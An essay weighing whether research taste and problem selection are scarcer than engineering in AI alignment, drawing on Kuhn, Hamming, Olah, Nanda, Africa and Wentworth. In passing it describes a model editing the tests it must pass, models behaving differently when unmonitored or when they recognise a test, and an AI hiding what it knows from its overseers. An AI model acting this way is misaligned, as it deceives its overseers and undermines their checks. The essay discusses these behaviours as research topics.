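# Whether research taste and problem selection are scarcer than engineering in AI alignment

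## What research taste, problem selection and engineering mean

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some researchers in the field argue that people who can choose the right questions are far scarcer than people who can build and run experiments. Others, including some at laboratories that are hiring, report that they have plenty of questions but too few engineers to work on them.

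Two hypothetical projects show the difference between problem selection and engineering. In the first, five skilled engineers spend a year building a test suite that measures how politely a chatbot declines forbidden requests. The code is clean, the sample includes a hundred thousand conversations, and anyone can rerun the tests. But nobody on the team has a reason to think that polite refusals today predict anything about a system capable of deceiving its developers. In the second, a researcher working alone writes forty prompts by hand to test whether a model behaves differently when it has evidence that nobody is monitoring it. Her script keeps crashing and her sample is too small to settle the question, but the answer would change what developers can infer from every other safety test they run. People who think problem selection is scarcer than engineering believe the field produces many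 projects like the first and too few that address questions like hers. Their opponents can reply that forty prompts won't convince anyone until somebody rebuilds the experiment properly.

### The basic terms

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that "alignment" can refer to different targets, and that researchers have extended the term from single models to populations of interacting AI agents. A researcher worried about one model disobeying its developer will list different important problems from one worried about thousands of agents dealing with each other, even before either exercises any research taste.

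*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats alignment as a core part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes organisational processes and governance standards. The paper contrasts mainstream AI researchers, who measure success by how well a system performs a task, with alignment researchers, who want certain harmful outcomes never to occur. A team trying to prevent a loss of human control over advanced AI has no equivalent of the score that a translation team can watch improve. Even a failure rate of 0.1%, which is excellent in most of machine learning, could include a catastrophe.

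An agenda is a line of research with a stated problem, a method and a reason why success would help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes something close to one in a job posting titled *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The problem is misalignment that behavioural tests do not reveal. The method is to examine the model's internal activity, for example with probes, small classifiers that extract information from it. Success would help because developers could catch a badly aligned model that behaves well under test.

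Engineering, or execution, is building, running and debugging experiments, tools and production systems once somebody has set the question. It includes infrastructure, meaning the tools, codebases, datasets and computing power that many experiments rely on. The institute says its staff build large-scale pipelines for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs, and software for coordinating AI agents, among other things.

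Employers usually divide this work between two job titles. According to *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a short guide to the roles, the research scientist comes up with original ideas, and the research engineer sets up and runs the experiments for them. Scientist posts, unlike engineer posts, typically require a PhD or first-author papers at leading conferences. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, follows this division in its *Research Engineer* advertisement, which is for people to implement algorithms, run experiments and analyse the results. *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* (2025) quotes an AI laboratory's posting for researchers who can own an agenda, "including choosing impactful research problems". The laboratory had left that posting up, unchanged, since March 2023, perhaps because such people are very hard to find or because it always accepts applications.

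The two roles often overlap in practice, and the same guide adds that some teams make no distinction between them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, looks for alignment research engineers who could describe themselves as "both a scientist and an engineer", and the UK institute advertises the two titles as a single post. A *Research Scientist* posting from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco combined leading research with building the tooling to train and evaluate models. An unfilled vacancy for a research engineer is therefore weaker evidence that engineering skill is scarce than it looks. The laboratory may be short of people who write good code for large training runs, but it may equally be short of people who can do that and also notice when an experiment cannot answer its question.

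### Two definitions of taste

Chris Olah, who works on interpretability (understanding what goes on inside neural networks), defined taste narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems to work on. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he divided being a good researcher into taste and technique. Technique in machine learning means training models, programming well and managing distributed systems, which he compared to a chemist's handling of vials and pipettes. He also broadened taste slightly to include picking good approaches to a problem, which already takes some technical judgement.

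Other uses of the phrase are looser still. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the alignment discussion, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. *Two rules for good research taste*, whose author learned the phrase from Olah's essay, traces it to a 2009 note by Dah Ming Chiu. One of its two rules is advice about how to build things: build on technology that already works, by using deep learning and by starting from open-source code and extending it.

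Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, stated the broad definition explicitly in May 2025. He defines taste as the intuitions and judgements that guide a researcher through every ambiguous or open-ended decision in a project. The first and most visible decision is which problem to work on. Later the researcher has to decide which anomalies to investigate and which to dismiss as noise, whether a planned experiment will distinguish between two hypotheses, when to drop a line of work, and what claim messy results support. Nanda prefers the broad definition because he thinks getting better at one of these judgements tends to make people better at the others. He does distinguish them by how quickly researchers discover their mistakes, which matters for how people learn taste. This takes minutes to days for the design of an experiment and months or years for the choice of a problem.

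Good engineers routinely exercise taste in Nanda's sense. Suppose an engineer is training a model to write code and sees its scores jump overnight. She reads fifty of the outputs, finds that the model has learned to edit the tests it is supposed to pass, and sets up a rerun with tests it cannot edit. Her manager chose the research problem months ago. Under Olah's 2021 definition she has shown excellent technique, but under Nanda's she has shown taste, both in distrusting the jump and in designing the rerun.

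The choice of definition changes what the scarcity claim means. Under the narrow definition, "taste is scarcer than engineering" means that the field needs more people who can set its questions. Under the broad one, it comes close to meaning that the field needs better experimenters, and a laboratory that complains of a shortage of engineers might well agree. Evidence for one claim can also be mistaken for evidence for the other. If a research lead finds that junior staff don't know which result to follow up, that supports the broad claim but doesn't show whether anyone is choosing the wrong problems. "Problem selection" is a clearer name for the narrow ability, which is what most of the real disagreement is about.

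The two abilities also don't belong to separate groups of people. *Research Taste Exercises* includes the warning that nobody can have taste without theoretical knowledge and close, hands-on familiarity with the research.

### Kuhn on fields without a paradigm

Chemists also disagree about which problems matter, but the reason most often given for thinking that alignment researchers are worse off comes from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature science works within a paradigm, an accepted achievement that its members treat as a model for further work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes the function of a paradigm as supplying puzzles for scientists to solve. A preparadigmatic field does not yet have a paradigm, and its members do not yet agree on its central questions, methods and standards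 of success.

Kuhn's best-known example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when nearly every important experimenter had his own theory. One group took attraction and the charge produced by friction as fundamental, and put off any systematic study of conduction. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental. Those who thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors naturally studied conduction, and several of them tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, and once electricians had accepted that theory, they shared a guide to which experiments were worth performing. Before a field has such a guide, Kuhn wrote, all the facts that might bear on a subject are likely to seem equally relevant.

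A paradigm thus gives a community a criterion for choosing problems, which is that they can be assumed to have solutions. Kuhn thought that really pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, often fail that test, and that a paradigm can even insulate scientists from socially important questions that they cannot state in its terms. If alignment acquired a paradigm, its researchers would have agreed puzzles, but solving them might not make AI systems safe.

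In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, quoted Kuhn's description of optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the field from its foundations, and said that it "very much applies to alignment research". CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, calls the field "still pre-paradigmatic" in its textbook. As evidence, it says that researchers disagree about the main threat. Some think it is a sudden takeover by an AI system, and others think it is a gradual loss of human control. It adds that some researchers see little use in each other's agendas.

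It is less clear how deep the disagreement goes. Replying to comments on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth recalled a conversation with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluates grant applications. They expected to rank applications very differently, because they disagree about what matters most, but to mostly agree on which ones deserved funding. They were speculating, at a time when they thought money was abundant, and did not test this. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short entry from a group that studies the mathematical foundations of agency, also reports more agreement than the label "preparadigmatic" suggests. It says researchers broadly share a cluster of problems but lack the concepts and methods to make progress on them. If Dovetail is right, the missing skill is less about choosing among problems and more about turning a vague worry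 into a question that somebody could answer. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms intellectual progress social* doubted that people who call alignment preparadigmatic share a precise idea of what they mean, since most of them don't seem to have read Kuhn.

People also disagree about what to do if the field is preparadigmatic. One of Wentworth's commenters wanted researchers to make it paradigmatic by working directly on technical problems, and saw a risk in spending too long on conceptual agendas. Kuhn's history of electrical research gives some support to each side. A belief about what electricity was led researchers to the Leyden jar, which supports conceptual work, but Franklin then had an actual device to explain, which supports hands-on work.

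### Hamming's advice

The advice to work on important problems is much older than alignment research. In *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) told an audience at Bell Communications Research that people who do not work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. In thirty years at Bell Labs, he had seen colleagues work as hard as he did, or harder, and accomplish little. For a while he ate lunch with the chemists there and asked them what the important problems in their field were. About a week later he asked which of those problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not going to lead to anything important, and after that he had to eat elsewhere. Months later one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him that the question had bothered him all summer and had been worth thinking about, though he had not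 changed his research.

Alignment researchers have adopted the questions Richard Hamming asked colleagues at lunch. Wentworth recommends that newcomers start by asking what the most important problems in the field are and how they plan to solve them, because he thinks the most common mistake is to have no idea what the main obstacles are.

Hamming said that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it, however large its consequences. He thought researchers at Bell Labs were right not to work on antigravity or time travel. By this definition, importance depends partly on the available tools, so good engineering can make a previously unimportant problem important.

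### Important, rare, or the bottleneck

People who say taste is scarcer than engineering may mean that problem selection matters more, that fewer people are good at it, or that it is the field's bottleneck. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

In *How to do research*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman tells machine-learning researchers that the ability to choose the right problems is "even more important than your raw technical skill". This is a claim about importance rather than scarcity, and it would still be good advice in a field where most people chose problems well.

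Rarity is about numbers of people. Olah said in his interview that taste is probably harder to develop than technique, which is a reason to expect fewer people to have it. But a rare skill is only in short supply if the field needs more of it than it has. Good conductors are rarer than good violinists, and an orchestra needs one. A well-chosen question is also easy to share, since ten teams can work on it once somebody has written it down, whereas an engineer who spends Tuesday debugging one team's training run cannot spend it on another's. (This holds for problem selection. It fails for taste in Nanda's sense, because nobody can write down in advance which anomaly will turn out to matter.)

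The bottleneck is the input that would raise the field's useful output most if the field had one more unit of it, so it depends on what the field already has. A laboratory with twenty good questions and two engineers gains more from a third engineer than from a twenty-first question, even if only one person alive could have thought of the first twenty. With forty engineers, it might gain more from another question. Two organisations can therefore report opposite shortages at the same time and both be right about themselves. The answer also depends on how useful output is measured. People who count papers will tend to find that engineers are the bottleneck, since more engineers finish more papers. Measuring progress towards safe AI requires judging which papers helped, and that is close to the research taste whose scarcity is in dispute.

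One of Hamming's own stories shows how hard these claims are to separate. Bill Pfann, the Bell Labs scientist behind zone melting, a method of purifying materials, came to him with a vague idea, some equations and not much mathematics. Hamming thought the problem was interesting and showed him how to run the computers. Pfann kept working with almost no recognition from his own department and eventually won all the prizes in his field. He already had his problem when he came to Hamming and lacked a way to compute the answers, so the story only partly supports the view that the choice of problem counts for more than technique.

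## The argument from a field without agreed questions

If alignment lacks a paradigm, its researchers cannot take their questions ready-made from an accepted body of work, and somebody has to supply them. The main argument for calling problem selection the bottleneck starts there. Different researchers defend different parts of it, and in full it runs like this:

1. The value of a result depends on the question it answers.
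2. A preparadigmatic field has no agreed test of a good question.
3. People learn to choose questions from few and slow signals, so the supply of good choosers grows slowly.
4. Organisations can train engineers quickly or hire them from a large outside market.
5. Therefore good choosers are the bottleneck.

Alignment differs from a mature science because it has no agreed test. A doctoral student in a settled branch of chemistry can take a puzzle from the end of her supervisor's last paper and be fairly confident that it has a solution and that other chemists will care about it. An alignment researcher who does the same may spend three years extending a line of work that half her colleagues consider useless. She has to judge for herself which problems are worth pursuing at a stage when the chemist can rely on her field's judgement.

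The value of a result depends on its question, but also on whether the result is right. A badly run experiment on a vital question can leave people worse informed than before. Some work also keeps its value even when its question turns out to be pointless. For example, a fast library for reading a model's internal activity can still be used after the project it was written for fails.

The last step of the argument also has a gap, because a skill can be rare without being in short supply. The argument works only if the field already has too few people to choose problems for the engineers it employs.

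### Do researchers agree about good questions?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, measures how often AI models share experienced safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals. On its 92 pairs, the estimated agreement among humans is 77%. If alignment had no shared standards at all, experienced researchers would agree only about half the time.

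That is well above chance, but it probably overstates how much researchers agree in ordinary life. Baig and colleagues wanted a benchmark with high agreement, so they had the researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only the judgements that people said they were strongly confident in. Even then, almost a quarter of the comparisons came out the other way. People can also agree and be wrong. Two eighteenth-century electricians with the same mistaken theory would have agreed about which experiments to run. A more defensible premise is that researchers share some judgement about questions but have no accepted way to find out who is right when they differ.

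A more basic objection is that alignment is the wrong kind of activity for Kuhn's categories. Parts of it resemble a large engineering programme such as Apollo, which landed people on the Moon, more than they resemble a young science. Kuhn's early scientists disagreed about ends, including what would count as explaining something. Alignment researchers mostly agree about the end, which is an advanced AI system that is good for humanity, and are confused about the means. Besides, AI agents are complicated, and a future theory of them may look more like biology than physics. In that case nobody will do for alignment what Franklin did for electricity. Researchers will understand roughly what is going on and then face years of working out particular mechanisms, which takes a lot of hands. (Critics of the Kuhnian picture add that the evidence for it comes mostly from Kuhn's own case studies, which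 makes it a shaky basis for deciding whom to hire.)

The reply is that Apollo's engineers could check their progress. They could fire an engine on a test stand, and they knew what gravity would do to the spacecraft. Alignment researchers want to make a system safe before it exists, and that system might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. They can agree on the goal and still not know which component to build first. Apollo also depended on good early choices. NASA decided in 1962 to send a small lander down from a craft in lunar orbit instead of landing the whole ship, and a great deal of engineering followed from that decision.

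The objection seems right about some of the field. A team writing software to catch dangerous actions by a coding agent can plant a thousand such actions and count how many the software flags. It has a specification and a score, and it could use more engineers. A team trying to say what it would mean for a model to have a hidden goal has no specification or score. The argument is therefore stronger for research agendas that lack an agreed test of a good question.

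### How people learn to choose problems

Neel Nanda compares a new researcher's taste to an untrained neural network, which starts out poor and needs a lot of varied data. Researchers often find out within days that an experiment was bad, but only after months or years that a problem was, so he expects them to become good experimenters well before they become good at choosing projects. He tells beginners not to worry about this and to rely on mentors or established directions in the meantime. He also thinks taste from other fields often transfers badly and sometimes brings unhelpful habits. If so, organisations cannot look outside the field for people who choose problems well, as they can for programmers.

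Chris Olah gives much the same explanation in *Research Taste Exercises*. Testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year.

A researcher completes too few projects for her success rate alone to show whether she chooses problems well. Suppose she completes three a year and 60% of her choices succeed. By a rough calculation, she would need almost 200 projects, or about 65 years of work, to show that she does better than a coin toss, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate is too pessimistic because it counts each project only as a success or failure. Nanda recommends that researchers write down predictions in advance and ask afterwards whether a project failed through bad luck, poor execution or a poor choice, so that they learn more from each project. Still, a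 researcher whose code was buggy for six months may never learn whether her question was any good.

Olah's exercises are ways around the shortage of feedback. A researcher can list ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they disagree about. She can also learn from other people's papers how ideas she had but didn't pursue turned out. Someone who brainstorms regularly may have tens or hundreds of such ideas for every one she pursues. Olah expects these methods to yield orders of magnitude more feedback, though of lower quality. Nanda also suggests predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it. If such methods work well, the number of people who are good at choosing problems could grow faster than the argument assumes.

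But a student who learns from a mentor's ratings learns that mentor's taste. In an established science, decades of results have weeded out some of the worst judgement among senior people. In alignment, a mentor's judgement may have been tested only a few more times than the student's. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher whose response Olah collected, said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas everybody had dismissed. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored good advice and got nowhere are less likely to be asked for advice themselves.

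The alignment researcher David Demitri Africa (2026), in *Taste = saying things that are obvious*, describes slow feedback from a junior researcher's perspective. He and a colleague were studying evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher who advised them, suggested replaying data from real use of the model, which would take few resources. They tried comparing pairs of transcripts first and discovered after a few months that replay worked really well. On another project, Irving suggested starting with a systematic search through the possible designs for a document describing how a model should behave. They used a persona-based approach instead. The results were pretty good but hard to interpret, and Africa now thinks the search would have made them clearer.

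Africa remembers these cases because Irving turned out to be right, and in the second nobody has tried the alternative. They support the claim that people learn slowly whether a direction was good, but they also show that a good suggestion can be available on the first day. Africa lacked a reason to prefer Irving's idea to his own, and Irving apparently thought he was saying obvious things. A field in that position might get more out of the taste it already has by listening to certain people sooner, without training anyone new.

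Some researchers take the point about slow feedback further. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, people who doubt that AI systems will soon acquire research taste often argue that only time and real-world impact can establish how much an idea will matter, and that even peer review cannot. This claim is too strong to support the case that people who choose problems well are scarce. If only eventual impact reveals who they are, nobody can identify the people the field lacks, or know that it lacks them. Anyone who wants to recruit for taste has to hold that feedback is slow enough to keep the skill rare but informative enough for colleagues to recognise it.

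### Africa's four kinds of alignment work

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) gives a version of the argument in which organisations don't need a large market for engineers because AI systems will do most of the engineering. He wrote it in March 2026 as planning advice for his team, drawing partly on evidence from inside the UK AI Security Institute. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, now lists him on its profile page *David Demitri Africa* as a research scientist at Resolution, a new alignment organisation that some of the institute's staff helped to found.

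Africa thinks five properties of a task determine how quickly AI systems can take it over: how easily someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields of knowledge the task combines. He thinks these properties tend to go together, which gives four categories of work.

- Category A is specified technical execution, such as running a set of standard tests on a new model or implementing a safety protocol from a written description. Africa expected AI to automate nearly all of this, for most alignment purposes, within 6 to 12 months. Well-specified mathematics might take 6 to 12 months longer than experimental machine learning.
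- Category B is open-ended technical work within a domain, such as designing a new test for flattery or working out what a feature inside a model represents. AI systems had not yet saturated the benchmarks for this kind of work, but their scores were climbing readily, and he thought they were unlikely to hit a wall soon.
- Category C is formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question that somebody can work on. One example is defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model's behaving well in order to hide different aims) so exactly that a researcher could write a test for it and trust that the test measured the right thing. Africa expected AI to help as a brainstorming partner, perhaps doubling people's speed, with no step change within 18 months.
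- Category D is conceptual and strategic judgement, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing and what the field should concentrate on. He suspected that AI would automate this last.

His main claim is that most of his team's agendas are stuck in Category C. In three of the five, the researchers explicitly say they haven't found the right crisp questions. He concludes that the team should concentrate its own work on formalisation and strategy, and build tools to offload routine execution. In grantmaking and academia, he wants it to fund open-ended technical work and formalisation, but not routine execution. He also thinks, with low confidence, that it should hire a lot of people with good taste.

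Three out of five is suggestive, but it comes from one team, and the agendas' leaders presumably supplied the diagnosis. An agenda only a few months old will often lack precise questions, whoever runs it. Africa describes strategic judgement as his team's core function, so his account also implies that his team's speciality will be the last kind of work to lose its value. He acknowledges how little evidence he has, writing "Thin!" under the heading of quantitative evidence for formalisation and asking readers to tell him about any good benchmarks.

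It also matters which skill the three agendas lack. A researcher can choose an excellent problem, such as whether models will hide their aims, and still spend a year failing to turn it into an experiment. Turning a problem into an experiment is a different skill from choosing one, and it is close to what Dovetail thinks the field is missing. Africa's evidence supports a shortage of formalisers more directly than a shortage of people who know which problems matter.

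In one of Africa's own examples, the difficulty seems to be ordinary and technical. Google DeepMind has worked on debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a judge so that people can oversee them. He says this work has gone slowly even with very strong teams and access to automation. The obstacles included jurors whose verdicts were too closely correlated and a lack of datasets for measuring progress. Those teams had a question clear enough to work on, and they needed people to solve the problems that appeared once they started.

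Africa allows that strategic judgement might matter less than he thinks. He cites another researcher, Joe Carlsmith, who thinks people could reasonably verify a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, through several independent lines of evidence. If that is right, Africa says, the job becomes gathering and weighing a lot of evidence from Categories B and C. He also says taste might be only a shortcut through a search that a machine could do explicitly, in which case AI systems might acquire it quite suddenly.

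Africa reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research named a lack of taste, and of views about what to pursue, as the primary bottleneck to alignment. In the same essay, Africa reports that Greenblatt also called smart executors a key labour bottleneck. Both remarks could be true, but the second makes the first much weaker evidence of a shortage of people who can choose research problems.

Greenblatt's own account from spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, is narrower. When he tried to get AI systems to carry out small empirical safety projects, his biggest remaining obstacle was their poor taste or judgement. They made somewhat bad choices, or considered something good when it wasn't. His claim is about AI systems, and he uses "taste" broadly to cover any decision that isn't straightforward, including decisions about code, so it is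 little evidence that human alignment researchers choose the wrong problems. He even says that in AI research generally, very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would produce large speed-ups, because much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work.

His experience does support the idea that judgement is harder to automate than execution. He thinks AI systems' taste is improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. If that continues, human judgement will become the scarcer input in automated projects, even if it isn't scarce in the field today.

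### When slow supply becomes a bottleneck

A simple model with illustrative figures shows how much depends on the numbers of people already in the field. Let T be the number of agenda-setters, people who choose questions well, and E the number of engineers. Suppose that useful output equals the square root of T × E. The two inputs carry equal weight, since doubling either raises output by 41%.

With 10 agenda-setters and 40 engineers, output is √400, or 20. Adding an eleventh agenda-setter raises it to √440, about 20.98, while adding a forty-first engineer raises it to √410, about 20.25. One more agenda-setter therefore adds about four times as much as one more engineer, even though the formula weights the two skills equally.

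The factor of four is the ratio of engineers to agenda-setters, and it depends on giving them equal weights. With 25 of each, an extra person of either kind would add the same amount. The two hires would also be equally useful with 10 agenda-setters and 40 engineers if engineering carried four times the weight of agenda-setting, so that output were T^0.2 × E^0.8. Somebody who believes that choosing questions is scarcer than engineering has to defend some combination of weights and headcounts, and slow training alone doesn't establish either.

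The square-root formula also assumes that more of one input can partly make up for less of the other. Suppose instead that every project needs exactly one lead and four engineers. With 10 leads and 30 engineers, the field can staff seven and a half projects. Another engineer adds a quarter of a project and another lead adds nothing, so engineers are the bottleneck. If there are 60 engineers instead, the field can staff ten projects with 20 engineers left over, so another lead adds a whole project and another engineer adds nothing. With 10 leads and exactly 40 engineers, the field has to add both a lead and an engineer to increase its output.

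Real research is probably somewhere in between. Greenblatt could often compensate for AI systems' poor taste by having them complete a project much more thoroughly, which he describes as "effectively doing more low value work". Africa says researchers at Anthropic might similarly run ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a large one. So labour can replace some judgement, but it takes a lot of labour to do so. Fixed teams are more realistic when a lead has to explain a half-formed idea in person, because she can do that for only a few people at a time.

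Hiring costs affect whom a funder should hire, but not which input is the bottleneck. In the square-root case, if an agenda-setter costs four times as much to find, train and pay as an engineer, a funder gets about the same output per pound from either. If the agenda-setter costs eight times as much, engineers give about twice the output per pound. The funder should then hire engineers, even though agenda-setters are still the bottleneck by definition, because one more of them would add the most output. The slow training that makes good agenda-setters scarce is also likely to make them expensive. With fixed teams and 30 engineers, another lead isn't worth hiring at any price.

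Training also takes up agenda-setters' own time. Suppose the 10 agenda-setters each spend a tenth of their time on mentoring for three years, and this produces two new agenda-setters. During those three years the field has the equivalent of nine agenda-setters, and output drops from 20 to about 19. Afterwards it has twelve, and output rises to about 21.9. The programme makes up the lost output a little over four and a half years after it began. A funder who expects the decisive AI systems within three years would do better to let the agenda-setters spend that time on research.

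The model also supports Africa's claim that good direction-setting becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. Suppose AI quadruples the engineering available to the 10 agenda-setters, from 40 units to 160. Output doubles to 40, and an extra agenda-setter now adds about 2 instead of about 1. The value of an extra engineer depends on where the additional 120 units come from. If AI tools make each engineer four times as productive, an extra engineer adds 0.5, twice as much as before, and an agenda-setter is still worth about four engineers. If AI agents supply the additional units without making engineers more productive, an extra engineer adds only about 0.125, and an agenda-setter is worth nearly sixteen.

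Africa's advice to stop funding implementation capacity could be a mistake in the first case but makes sense in the second. He makes a partial exception for people who can build tools around AI systems or are unusually good at directing them.

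## The charge that researchers choose easy problems

Hiring more people who choose problems well would do little good if the field then rewarded them for choosing easy ones. Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that it does. He opens with an old joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is, even though he lost them in the park. Wentworth thinks the large majority of AI safety researchers are streetlighting, which means working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, whether or not the answer matters.

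He had hoped that alignment would develop a paradigm and then advance much faster. By December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead". Something like a paradigm had begun to form, but around easy problems, and he doubts that solving them would do much for humanity's survival.

Wentworth takes this as given in the essay, refers doubters to older arguments by himself and Nate Soares, and concentrates on how it could have come about. He apologises to the researchers he is criticising and admits that he is speculating about their thinking.

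### Alice, Bob and visible output

Two of his explanations use the same research problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to get an AI system to report information it has when the people asking can't see it for themselves. Suppose a system guards a museum, and its trainers judge its work from the security cameras. A thief takes a painting and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The footage looks normal, but the system has inferred that the painting is gone.

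An obvious approach is to train a second system to answer questions about what the first one knows, and to reward it for correct answers. This training gives no reason to expect an honest system, because people can only mark the answers they can check. On those, a system that tells the truth and one that always says what a person watching the footage would conclude both get full marks.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers fresh from computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, realises she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. In other versions she carries on until she burns out or her funders notice that she has produced nothing. Bob spends the same months on debate, the method in which AI systems argue before a judge. He gets some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he stays, and funders keep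 paying him. In Wentworth's view, Bob has done nothing about any likely bottleneck, but it is much easier to see that he has results than to measure whether his work improves humanity's chances.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers take hard problems and 50 take easy ones. In each round of funding, 30% of the people on hard problems and 80% of the people on easy ones have results, and funders keep only those people. After one round, 15 people remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. After two rounds, an average of 4.5 and 32 remain, so about 88% of the survivors work on easy problems. Even if 90 of the 100 newcomers had started on hard problems, easy work would have grown from 10% of the field to 44% after two rounds, with an average of 8.1 people left on hard problems and 6.4 on easy ones.

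The calculation does not include the value of the work, so the result would be 88% whether the easy problems were the most valuable in the field or worthless. The mechanism shows how a field could drift towards easy work without anyone deciding that it should, but it does not show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth concedes that, under his model, it is entirely possible that the easy things are the right things to work on.

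Still, the mechanism matters for what is scarce. Alice's choice of problem was sound by Wentworth's standards. If she is typical, training more people to have her judgement would mostly increase the number of researchers the funding system loses, and the field lacks patience with researchers who have little to show. Some of Wentworth's commenters wanted researchers to publish their failures. Suppose funders counted a good explanation of why ELK is hard as a research result, and therefore kept 60% of the people on hard problems in each round. Then 18 of them would survive two rounds alongside the 32 on easy problems, and the share of easy work would be 64%. Funders would need to be able to tell Alice from someone who had wasted a few months, and one commenter doubted that any large funder can.

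Another commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident about his example, because the known objections to ELK and debate concern worst cases and nobody has proved that a combination of partial methods must fail. So Alice may have given up at the first serious obstacle, and Bob's small results may be early steps towards something useful.

### When it makes sense to look under the light

LessWrong users score older posts in an annual review. In the 2024 review, one user gave *The Field of AI Alignment* minus four points and said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". Hamming would have accepted the principle, since he refused to call a problem important unless somebody had a reasonable way to attack it.

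Changing the joke shows when this reply works. Suppose the drunk man isn't sure where he dropped his keys. He thinks there is a 10% chance that they are under the light and a 90% chance that they are in the park. An hour's search has a 90% chance of finding them if they are under the light, but only a 5% chance if they are in the park. Searching under the light therefore gives him a 9% chance of finding his keys, and searching the park gives him 4.5%, so he should start with the light. But if he finds nothing in the first hour, the chance that the keys are under the light falls to about 1%. A second hour there would give him about a 1% chance of finding them, and an hour in the park nearly 5%.

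In the original version, the man knows the keys are in the park, so the light is no use to him. Wentworth thinks alignment researchers are in that position, or ought to know that they are. A more moderate critic could say that easy problems were worth trying, but that so many people have now tried them that the next researcher should work on something else. In the discussion that followed, one defender of theoretical work argued roughly this, saying that empirical research is valuable but much less neglected than theory, so an extra theorist would add more than an extra empirical researcher. That is a claim about the bottleneck in the strict sense, and it can be true even if nobody in the field is fooling themselves.

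Researchers can also spend too long on the problems they consider hard. A commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment those are. Paul Christiano, whose research group posed the ELK problem, once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic theorist of AI risk. Most views about the core of the problem must therefore be wrong, and a researcher who sticks to hers may spend years on an irrelevant question or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that this stubbornness had historically harmed alignment about as much as streetlighting (choosing problems because they are easy), and noted that many of the leading agendas of 2018 had made little progress.

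Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, has some sympathy with the charge of streetlighting but doubts that it condemns the whole field. He says that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, but a few people do good work anyway. He estimates that at least 90% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. He also recalls the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that did nothing to solve the real problem of understanding. They were partly right that the networks were shallow, but wrong to conclude that they were no progress at all.

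Wentworth agreed that 90% of anything is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most followers. Gao answered that this had been true of AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which described how models improve with size. Gao now ranks that paper among the most important. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that bad work's popularity dooms a field, though the comparison is weaker on funding, because the people who scaled up language models had an employer willing to pay for unfashionable work and Alice has no such employer.

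The exchange also made clearer which problems Wentworth considers easy. He spared interpretability, and said it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. But Gao had suggested four other lines of work, and Wentworth called them basically useless for aligning systems significantly smarter than people:

- deliberately producing misaligned models in order to study them
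- studying how neural networks generalise from their training (with one mathematical approach excepted)
- building reward models that stay accurate when another system optimises hard against them
- finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves

Somebody who thinks even one of these is valuable will count many fewer streetlighters than he does.

### A theory that suits the company

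Selection can also favour some theories over others. Wentworth imagines an AI company head who wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. The executive needs a safety strategy, perhaps for political cover or because he is sincerely worried, so he consults two prominent thinkers. One says that alignment is very hard and that racing to build AGI is incompatible with it. The other's theory, read generously, might sometimes permit racing. The executive adopts the second theory, and the version that spreads through his company is more favourable to racing than the thinker's own. Wentworth names the executive Sam and the thinkers Eliezer and Paul "for no particular reason", but nearly all his readers will have thought of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Christiano.

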